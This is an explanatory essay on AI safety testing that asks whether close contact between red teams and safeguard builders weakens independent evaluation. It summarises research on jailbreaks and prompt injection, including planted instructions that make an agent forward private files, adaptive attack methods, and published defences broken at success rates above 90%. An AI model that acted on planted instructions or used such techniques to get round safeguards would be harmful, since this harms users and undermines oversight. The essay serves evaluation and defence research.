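# Does close collaboration between attackers and defenders make AI safety evaluations less independent?

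## What attackers, defenders and independence mean in AI safety testing

Companies that build large AI models add safeguards against misuse. A developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, and ban accounts that keep making them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines a safeguard as any technical intervention a developer uses to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

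AI developers usually test safeguards by having employees and outsiders attack them. These attackers increasingly work with the people who build the safeguards, which makes repairs quicker. But governments, customers and the public also rely on the tests to learn how safe a system is, and it is unclear whether people who help repair a system can still measure its safety.

### Who takes part

The *defenders* are the people who build and repair the system or safeguard under test. At a large developer, they are usually a dedicated safeguards team. The *attackers*, or *red team*, are people or programs that test the system or its safeguards by trying to make them fail. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. The red team in this example includes contractors whom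 the developer hires for their skill at breaking safeguards, and members of the public who enter a bug bounty, a competition with cash prizes for finding weaknesses. Many developers also have an in-house red team, which knows the system better than outside testers do.

A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models, safeguards or practices. Examples include METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming against its overseers. Governments also run evaluators, including UK AISI and, in the United States, CAISI. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of these government bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they set up under another name in November 2024. *Best Practice* (2026), the network's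 guide for third-party evaluators, covers automated tests of what models can do but excludes the red teaming of safeguards.

The term "third-party assessment" covers several kinds of work that developers want from outsiders. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own work by re-running its tests (replication), examining whether they measure what they should (methodology review), or tracing the argument from the results to the safety conclusion (holistic review). In robustness work, the outsider uses its own methods, either for an open-ended assessment of the model or for adversarial testing (red teaming). In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or extra staff for the developer's internal tests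 and hardly checks any claim.

### One test from start to finish

In this invented example, a developer called Larkfield is about to release an AI assistant. It has hired Tern, a small outside red team, to find out whether the developer's safeguards stop the assistant from helping with cyberattacks.

First, specialists in computer crime draw up 40 requests that a criminal might plausibly make. Each request is a goal, and an attack is one attempt to reach it. Tern may reword the request, split it into innocent-looking parts, or wrap it in a long, misleading conversation. A technique that gets past the safeguards is a *jailbreak*, and the whole collection of attacks is the *attack set*. Poorly chosen requests can spoil the test. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study by Chu and colleagues,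 which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests categorized as political activities, complying with only one would clearly have broken the usage policy of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

Tern then attacks a version of the assistant that has the safeguards Larkfield plans to release. Tern makes ten attempts at each request, for 400 attempts in all. Clymer and colleagues let attackers take the requests in any order, search the internet and black markets for known jailbreaks, use other AI models, and resubmit answers until the score is high enough. The developer also records how long each attacker works and plots a curve for each one of requests fulfilled against hours of effort. Time matters because a safeguard that takes weeks to break may still deter most criminals.

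The next step is to grade 400 answers. Clymer and colleagues score each one from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model would be without safeguards. Larkfield and Tern use a second language model to grade each answer, with only yes or no as possible grades.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal; a lower rate means a more robust defence. If 24 of Tern's 400 attempts succeed, the rate is 6%. But if those 24 successes cover 14 of its 40 requests, a rate of 35% is also accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates generally count goals achieved rather than successful attacks, despite the name, and that the result can then depend heavily on the number of tries. An attack that works one time in a hundred has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries. They take the number 392 from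 a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, who gave their own method 392 tries at each request and a rival method one. Huang and colleagues' method scored 89% against the rival's 31%, and they concluded that theirs was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tried having no jailbreak at all. For Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, Chu and colleagues had reported that 31% of their 160 requests succeeded as they stood, with one response to each. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each request, at a setting that makes the output more random, and counted a request as successful if any of the 50 was. The rate came to 83%. (The two groups used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap of that size is unlikely to come from the judging.)

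Judges make mistakes as well, and their effect is easy to calculate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The reported rate will then on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If 6% of attacks truly succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes will report a success rate of about 10% (0.9 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.94). Nearly half of those reported successes are false alarms, and the share grows as the defence improves. Reported rates for two systems may also not be comparable, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In a worked example from the same paper, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms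 on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report the claim under test, the exact system and safeguards, the attackers' methods and budget, and the checks they made for distortion. Tern's report would then include both the 6% and the 35%, with ten attempts per request, the number of people and days, and what Tern knew about the safeguards when it started. It would also include what Larkfield knew about Tern's attacks.

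### Four meanings of independence

Was Tern's test independent? Writers on AI evaluation use the word for at least four conditions, and they often run them together.

Independence can mean that the defender has not seen the attacks. If Larkfield's safeguards team had never seen Tern's attacks or received results on them, the 6% reflects how the safeguards perform against new attacks. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, has built a programme for testing capabilities on the same idea. Developers volunteer their models, and the agency runs them on blind data in a sequestered environment, which lowers the risk that the test material was used in training.

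Independence can also mean that the evaluator has no stake in the result. Clymer and colleagues worry about red teamers who are paid a salary by the developer, own its shares and don't want to hold up a release. They would rule out equity and pay contractors a flat wage, plus a bonus for breaking more of the safeguards. Such a bonus is also a stake, but it rewards finding failures. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers payment to all its third-party assessors, though some choose to decline it, and never makes payment contingent on results.

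Others use "independence" to mean the freedom to choose what to investigate. The Frontier Model Forum calls something close to this "methodological independence". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating ones the company has picked. UK AISI had part of this freedom when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts devised their own attack, a single pattern that defeated the safeguards across a set of malicious cyber queries, but OpenAI had supplied the queries.

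Independence can also mean *editorial control*, the evaluator's right to decide what its report concludes and says. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The company gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons, and METR and Apollo Research have both published reports after such a review. The same page describes outside teams that use their own methods and receive a fee that does not depend on their findings, but need OpenAI's permission to publish those findings. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. That influence matters most in *embedded assessments*, where outside evaluators have access to a developer's internal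 systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices.

Larkfield could set up its test in any of the following ways.

| Arrangement | Defender has not seen the attacks | Evaluator has no stake | Evaluator chooses where to look | Evaluator decides what is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's in-house red team hides its attacks from the safeguards team | Yes | No | Within limits that managers set | No |
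| Tern writes its own attacks for a fixed fee; Larkfield keeps no logs but must approve the report | Yes | Partly: Tern would like another contract | Yes | No |
| Tern takes no money, runs a list of attacks that Larkfield wrote, and publishes freely | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tern lives on grants and publishes freely, but reuses attacks that it has already sent to Larkfield for repair | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

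The in-house team has the closest ties to Larkfield, but its figure may be a fair measure of how well the safeguards handle unfamiliar attacks, provided the team tried hard and reports honestly. Tern's figure in the last arrangement may overstate how well the safeguards work, even though Tern owes Larkfield nothing, because Larkfield has had the chance to repair them against those attacks. An outsider who checks only who paid whom would wrongly take Tern's figure as the better measure of how the safeguards handle unfamiliar attacks.

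### Two directions of information

When Tern and Larkfield work together, information moves both ways, and the effects on the attack success rate are opposite.

The attacker gives the defender its prompts, successful jailbreaks and scores, which the defender uses to make repairs. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* counts feedback on specific attacks among the benefits of outside testing, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits its work with CAISI and UK AISI with concrete improvements to its systems. But Larkfield may have blocked Tern's particular attacks and left the underlying weakness in place. A second test with similar attacks would then understate the risk, giving a lower success rate than an unfamiliar attacker could achieve.

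Defenders give attackers descriptions of the filters, results of internal tests and lists of known weaknesses. With these, an attacker can mount an *adaptive attack*, one designed after the defence is fixed and with knowledge of how it works. This tends to raise the attack success rate. The result may overstate what a criminal without that knowledge could do, but this is the safer error for anyone who wants an upper bound on the risk. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to know at least as much about the safeguards as real misusers will. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving testers documentation of known vulnerabilities so that they do not duplicate effort, but testers who start from the developer's list may also adopt the developer's assumptions about where the weaknesses are.

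Information can flow both ways through the same connection. Every prompt that Tern sends to the assistant may end up in Larkfield's logs, so Tern may reveal its attacks while learning about the defence. UK AISI asks developers to brief it on their safeguards and internal results, but it also wants guarantees that they will not log its tests, and it avoids revealing its full method. Larkfield and Tern could likewise share information in only one direction. The term "close collaboration" covers both one-way and two-way sharing, so the effects of each flow have to be weighed separately.

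### Red, blue and purple teams

In cybersecurity, a red team attacks and a blue team defends. In *purple teaming*, the two work together and explain their moves to each other. Meta borrowed the idea for generative AI with its Purple Llama initiative, as VentureBeat's *Meta champions a new era in safe gen AI with Purple Llama* describes.

European financial regulators restrict when red and blue teams may work together. The European Union (2025) regulation on testing financial firms defines the blue team as defenders who do not know that a test is under way. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) sets a minimum of twelve weeks for the secret, active red-team phase. Within ten weeks of the end of that phase, both teams must hold a purple exercise to review what happened and plan repairs. The guidance does not intend purple teaming to replace the secret phase. It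 allows a limited form during that phase only as a last resort, for example when the defenders have discovered the test and its secrecy cannot be restored, and only if the test manager approves.

Larkfield and Tern are under no such rule. Suppose they spend six months in weekly contact, and the share of requests on which Tern succeeds at least once falls from 35% to 5%. Larkfield may have made its assistant much safer. But its safeguards team may have just learned Tern's habits, or Larkfield may have steered the later rounds toward the parts it had already fixed. Tern may also have tried less hard because it now knows the people at Larkfield and hopes for another contract. Since any of these would produce the same 5%, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain against an attacker Larkfield has never met. It also leaves open whether the two could have worked this closely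 and still found out.

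## How the order of moves changes a robustness score

Much of the fall in Larkfield's attack success rate, from 35% to 5%, may be due to the order of moves. If Tern reruns its old attacks on filters that Larkfield has rebuilt to stop them, the success rate will probably drop. If Tern instead designs its attacks after seeing the new filters, the rate may be far higher, even though the teams and filters are the same.

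### Two inequalities and an example

Write L(d, a) for the success rate of attack a on defence d. Let A be every attack that an adversary could mount within some budget, and K the smaller collection that the testers know about. For any one defence d,

max of L(d, a) over a in K ≤ max of L(d, a) over a in A

because every attack in K is also in A. The two sides are equal only if K happens to contain an attack as good as the best one there is. A *static evaluation*, a test with a fixed attack set that does not change in response to the defence, therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the true worst case may lie far above it.

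The other inequality concerns the order of moves. The defender chooses d to push the success rate down, and the attacker chooses a to push it up. Then

max over a of (min over d of L(d, a)) ≤ min over d of (max over a of L(d, a)).

On the left, the attacker commits to an attack and the defender picks the best reply. On the right, the defender commits and the attacker replies. To see why the inequality holds, take any attack a′ and any defence d′. The best defence against a′ lets through no more than d′ does, so min over d of L(d, a′) ≤ L(d′, a′). The best attack on d′ succeeds at least as often as a′ does, so L(d′, a′) ≤ max over a of L(d′, a). Joining the two gives min over d of L(d, a′) ≤ max over a of L(d′, a). This is true for every a′ and d′, including the a′ that makes the left side largest and the d′ that makes the right side smallest. (If there are infinitely many attacks or defences,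 suprema and infima replace the maxima and minima, and the argument is the same.)

Moving second can therefore never hurt, but the inequality doesn't tell us how much it helps. Suppose that Tern can get a forbidden answer by hiding the request in a story or by splitting it into innocent-looking parts. Larkfield can build a filter that catches every story or one that catches every split request, but it can't run both because that would block too many ordinary users. Each attack succeeds 80% of the time against the filter designed for the other.

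| | Story attack | Split attack |
|---|---|---|
| Story filter | 0% | 80% |
| Split filter | 80% | 0% |

If Tern commits to an attack before Larkfield picks its filter, Larkfield picks the matching filter and the attack success rate is 0%. If Larkfield commits first, Tern uses the other attack and the rate is 80%.

Larkfield can keep the attack success rate below 80% even when it moves first, by tossing a coin at the start of each conversation to decide which filter runs. If Tern can't see the result, either attack faces the filter that doesn't stop it half the time, so it succeeds 40% of the time. Any other odds are worse for Larkfield. If the story filter runs with probability p, the story attack succeeds at a rate of 0.8 × (1 − p) and the split attack at 0.8 × p, and the larger of these is smallest when p is one half. Tern can also guarantee itself a 40% success rate by tossing a coin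 to choose its attack, so it doesn't matter who commits first when both sides can randomise.

Mathematicians have proved versions of this for image classifiers, where much of the theory began. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied a game in which neither side randomises and the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing the images. They showed that this game has no equilibrium, because one side can always gain by changing its choice. They also showed that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. According to *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021), when both sides may randomise, the result is the same whichever side moves first.

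However, the 40% is the attacker's success rate per attempt. With a new coin flip for each attempt, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. Randomising helps most when a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker, such as a banned account.

Close contact between Larkfield and Tern can make both inequalities apply at once. Tern's file of past attacks is a small K, and Larkfield picks its filter to suit that K. If the file holds only story attacks, the story filter will score 0% on the file even though the filter's worst case is 80%.

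### Attacks designed after the defence

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem years before chatbots had safeguards. An *adversarial example* is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. They usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. A higher score means a stronger defense, unlike a higher attack success rate.

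Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that comes after the defence is finished and exploits knowledge of it. They restrict it only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. If the defender then changes the defence, an adaptive attack has to account for the new version. The definition assumes a *frozen defence*, one that nobody may change until the measurement is finished.

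Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data. Machine-learning researchers train a model on one batch of examples and hold back another, the test set, so that they can measure performance on examples that had no influence on the model. An attack that the defender saw before the last repair is more like training data. (The comparison extends to a known weakness of test sets, which lose their value as people keep consulting them.)

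They also recommend letting the attacker choose a technique separately for each input. If one technique works on half of Tern's requests and another works on the other half, reporting either one alone gives an attack success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both will succeed on every request.

In their own case study, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defenders had argued that these would hold against an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues got past six of them completely and one partially. One team had tested its randomised defence against a few random patterns and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out the broader attack, and accuracy on attacked images fell from 32.8% to zero.

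They could not push accuracy below the claimed level for the remaining two defenses, both of which trained the classifier on adversarial examples. In the better known one, by Madry and colleagues, the training program keeps building new attacks against the current version of the classifier. This approximates the right-hand side of the inequality, min over d of max over a, whereas training on a fixed list prepares the classifier only for the attacks on that list. The resulting classifier still labelled just 47% of attacked images correctly, so a defense that survived the test was not necessarily safe.

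In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had withstood adaptive attacks by their own designers, and broke every one. They reduced the robust accuracy of one version of a defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. A detector reported to catch 71.4% of attacks caught none of theirs. The designers of all but one of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

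The defence authors had, at least formally, moved second when they attacked their own work, and they still overrated it. Tramèr and colleagues found that people often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. For the 50.0% claim, the authors had stopped their attacks after 20 to 40 steps and had not repeated them. To break the thirteen defences, the attackers needed only existing techniques, which they adapted to each one.

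The pattern continued with "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a 2024 defence that combines a classifier's predictions across several image resolutions and several internal layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its original code and tested it with AutoAttack, the standard attack package used in the original evaluation. Robust accuracy was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two common image datasets. When the team adapted its attacks to the defence, robust accuracy fell to 11% and 14%.

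They also checked the original test by rebuilding the classifier's last layer so that a successful attack was certain to exist near every image, then running the original attack code. The code found one only 60% of the time. This kind of check helps anyone judging a reassuring score, because it shows whether the attacker could have found a weakness that was definitely there.

But attackers make mistakes too. Four of the authors had published an earlier version of the report with a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the rules permitted, which made the defence look weaker than it was. Stanislav Fort, who had designed the defence, found the bug. The wrong figures might have stood for longer if the two sides had not been in contact.

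### Twelve defences for language models

Along with jailbreaks, language models brought the threat of *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user, and the agent follows them. For example, an email or a web page might contain an instruction to forward private files to a stranger.

By 2025, designers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection were mostly testing them on old collections of attacks, or with generic attack programs on small budgets. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, regarded this as worse practice than image researchers had followed a decade earlier. The fourteen authors, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked twelve published defences of four kinds:

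- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which text is trustworthy, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** The designers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for signs of an attack.
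- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about, and look for signs that the material has hijacked the model.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues got above 90% against most of the twelve defenses. On jailbreaks, they reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Their attacks on StruQ and Data Sentinel also succeeded every time. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, where Nasr and colleagues reached 96%.

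The attacks came from four families. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to find changes in wording that help the attacker. In reinforcement learning, a second language model proposes attacks, and training strengthens whatever worked. Search methods keep a pool of promising attempts and have a language model produce variations on the best ones. In the fourth family, people write the attacks. All four methods propose an attack, score it, keep the best attempts and try again, which a fixed attack set can't do.

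The budgets were moderate for a well-funded attacker. The search attack could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, but it mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Where it succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries to reach the first success, depending on the model and the defence. Against the filters, the attack program also had access to the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not get. The reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five tries for each case.

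Most of these comparisons used 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table compares the search attack with AgentDojo's own fixed attack on two of the models Nasr and colleagues tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
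| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack beat Spotlighting almost as often as it beat the undefended model, so Spotlighting was doing very little there even before anyone adapted the attack. (The paper's figure of 1% for Spotlighting comes from pairing it with the MetaSecAlign model.) On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time even with no defence, so it could not show whether a defence helped. The search attack's results suggest that Spotlighting and PIGuard gave that model some real protection, although results vary a good deal between runs and there was only one run per scenario. With PIGuard in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks,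 compared with 74% without it.

Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with $20,000 in prizes, which drew over 500 people. The contestants did not know which defences they faced, if any, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and revise their attempts. They beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded on each, while the program succeeded on 69%. That comparison favours the crowd because hundreds of people shared the work. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the program outperformed the other two.

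Counting a defence as broken if anyone in a crowd of attackers succeeds is a severe standard, and the success rates per submission look quite different. In one contest task on Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON failed by the worst-case standard, but it may still have made the attack perhaps 25 times as much work, which matters if the aim is deterrence.

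### The effect of learning from the defender

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's success rate because the attacker gets more chances to be lucky and also learns from earlier attempts. This learning is the advantage of moving second, and *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the 2026 ICML conference, separates it from the effect of extra chances. The benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another, for example into revealing a password or approving a paper on forged authority. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time.

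Counting only the opening round, attackers succeeded against 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defending model. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Claude, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still climbing. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues submitted to the conference has slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

On three of the scenarios, they then gave every attacker 15 tries but hid the earlier exchanges from half of the attackers. Those who could see the exchanges won 13 of 36 contests, and those who couldn't won none. The samples are small, but with equal tries, extra chances to get lucky can't explain the gap.

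In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report a similar comparison. With the same number of queries, an attacker that refined one line of attack did better than one that made independent attempts, and its lead tended to grow as the number of queries increased. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind let the attacking model apply lessons from one scenario to the next, and its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 65% to 95%.

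Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful attacks word for word. The attacks worked again 67.2% of the time against the model they had originally beaten, and 11.8% of the time against the other two models. Attacks of this kind are fitted closely to their target, so testers may learn little about one model from attacks gathered on another. The same may be true of a model before and after a repair, although a repaired model usually differs less from the original than another company's model does.

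A fairer way to measure a repair is to let the attacker respond to it. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it, and had the attacker generate new attacks. Across six scenarios, the attacker's successes fell from 110 to 70 out of 270 contests. In two scenarios that relied on forged authority, they fell from 23 to none out of 90. In the password scenario, the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both before and after. Replaying old attacks could not have established that the repair worked against new ones in some scenarios but not all.

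### Defences that have held

Nasr and colleagues left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Planted instructions can't add a step to that plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They point out that such systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. But their result of twelve defences broken out of twelve covers only defences that could in principle fail the test.

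Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) later examined defences that enforce rules in ordinary software outside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, they warn that designers have tested these defences mostly on fixed attack sets, the practice that had already misled people about earlier defences. They tested one such defence, Progent, which checks every action against a list of permissions. With a small open model, the standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack they wrote specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

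That last figure is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attack, so their best attack should succeed at least 4.2% of the time. A lower rate suggests that the informed attack was weak or that the difference is noise. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point and say that a stronger attack remains to be tried.

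*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which an attacking agent revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. The agent made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Checking an answer for a secret is much easier than recognising harmful advice, so this success may not carry over to safeguards like Larkfield's.

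Sometimes an attack fails for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, tested its models with a published adaptive attack. In most cases the attack program never had even a partial success, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper left the runs out of its results instead of reporting an attack success rate of zero, stating that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

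### Skill, time and the choice of targets

Outside teams have repeatedly broken defences that had passed their designers' own tests. The outside teams and the designers also differed in skill, in time spent and in who chose the targets, which could explain much of the gap. These results may therefore be weaker evidence for independent evaluators than they seem.

Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four papers that broke image and language-model defences in bulk or in detail between 2018 and 2025, and Florian Tramèr is an author of three. Their results show what a few exceptional attackers can do. An outside team with no more experience than the designers might well have missed the same weaknesses.

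Kurakin and colleagues show how much the attacker's skill alone can affect a robustness score. They kept the defending model fixed, switched off the protections outside it, and changed only the attacking model. With up to 150 queries for each of 100 scenarios, three weaker versions of Gemini never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, so a test using only those attackers would have given it a perfect score. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios.

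More time has a similar effect. In the same experiment, raising the query limit from 150 to 320 increased the success rate from 13% to 34%. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A designer who has spent months building a defence may have only a few weeks left to attack it, while someone writing an attack paper can spend the whole project on attacks.

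Attackers also pick their targets. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs, and Nasr and colleagues left out the CaMeL family. Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 selection is harder to fault, because they chose their thirteen defences before attacking them and reported on all of them. But they chose defences that illustrated distinct ideas, and they chose at least one because they thought its idea rested on a common misconception. None of these papers gives the share of all published defences that a good attacker would break.

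It isn't clear that the attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second* were outsiders. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks, co-designed StruQ. Sander Schulhoff, who helped run the human contest, wrote the article from which the team took prompt sandwiching. Several of the authors work for Google, which makes Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues write that the person who proposes a defence is often best placed to find its weaknesses, and they advise designers to spend time trying to break their own work by hand.

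Developers can also move second by attacking their own defences. Google researchers wrote in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that they tested their defences with attacks adapted to them, so as not to rely on secrecy. Kurakin and colleagues work for the company whose model they broke, and they published the 34% figure.

None of these researchers ran an experiment that could separate these explanations. To measure the effect of order, one team would write a set of attacks, give a random half to the defender before the defence is frozen, and run both halves afterwards. The difference between the two success rates would be the defender's advantage from having seen the attacks. To measure the effect of being an outsider, two equally skilled teams, one on the developer's staff and one not, would attack the same frozen defence with the same tools, information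 and hours. Jain and colleagues' comparison of attackers with and without a memory comes closest to a clean test of order. It used only language models, so a wish to please an employer could not have affected the result.

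## How repeated feedback leaks a hidden attack set

Larkfield can fit its safeguards to Tern's attacks without seeing them. Suppose Tern writes 200 new attacks, keeps them on its own computers, and runs them against any version of the assistant that Larkfield sends. Tern returns only the attack success rate. Larkfield sends many versions over several months and releases the one with the lowest rate. Larkfield has then used the scores to choose a version that does well on those particular 200 attacks.

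A *sealed set* is a collection of attacks that the defender has neither seen nor received results on before the final measurement. Tern's set stopped being sealed when Tern returned the first score, although the attacks remained hidden.

### The best of fifty versions

Suppose attacks of the kind Tern writes succeed 20% of the time against every version, so no version is better than any other. A test with 200 attacks will rarely show exactly 20%, because some of the attacks Tern happened to write suit a given version and others don't. The standard error, which is the typical size of the miss, is

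√(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. If Larkfield tests one version once, the result is unbiased and will usually fall between 14% and 26%. If it tests 50 versions with independent errors, the luckiest will land about 2.25 standard errors below the truth on average, so the lowest rate will be about 13.6%. Larkfield could then report that it had cut successful attacks by a third, when it had improved nothing.

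Errors are rarely independent, though, because every version faces the same 200 attacks and versions of one assistant tend to fail on the same ones. If the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, part of each error is common to all the versions. Picking the lowest score exploits only the rest, so the expected drop is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The lowest of 50 scores would average 15.3% with ρ = 0.46 and 18.0% with ρ = 0.90.

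Yang and Chen (2026) measured both correlations on the same five closely related language models in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* The correlation was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two tests, but 0.46 for the score they used for ranking. That score gave the two tests equal weight, and the smaller one, with 1,319 questions against 14,042, contributed 91% of the noise. Larkfield could have the same problem if it picks versions by a plain average over types of harm. If one type has only eight attacks, luck on those eight may largely decide which version it picks.

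Larkfield's versions will also differ in quality, so picking the best one does some good. If their true rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the same as the measurement error, the version with the lowest measured rate out of 50 would measure about 11.0% and have a true rate of about 15.5%. The assistant is safer, but the measured improvement is twice the real one.

### Versions designed in response to earlier scores

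In these examples Larkfield could have written all 50 versions before the first test. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound for that case. With n attacks and k versions fixed in advance, the chance that any measured rate misses its true value by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n). With 200 attacks, ε is 13.8 percentage points for 50 versions and 17.5 for 5,000. Testing a hundred times as many versions increases the error by only about a quarter because k appears inside a logarithm.

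The bound no longer holds once Larkfield designs each version in the light of earlier scores, because the versions then depend on the attacks that measure them. This is the subject of *adaptive data analysis*, which Cynthia Dwork and several co-authors opened with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Blum and Hardt show how large the error can get in a prediction contest, where contestants guess n hidden yes-or-no labels and receive a score for each list of guesses. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject can proceed as follows:

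1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
3. For each label, submit whatever the majority of the kept lists guessed.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final list scores above chance on the hidden labels by order √(k/n), but would still score 50% on fresh labels.

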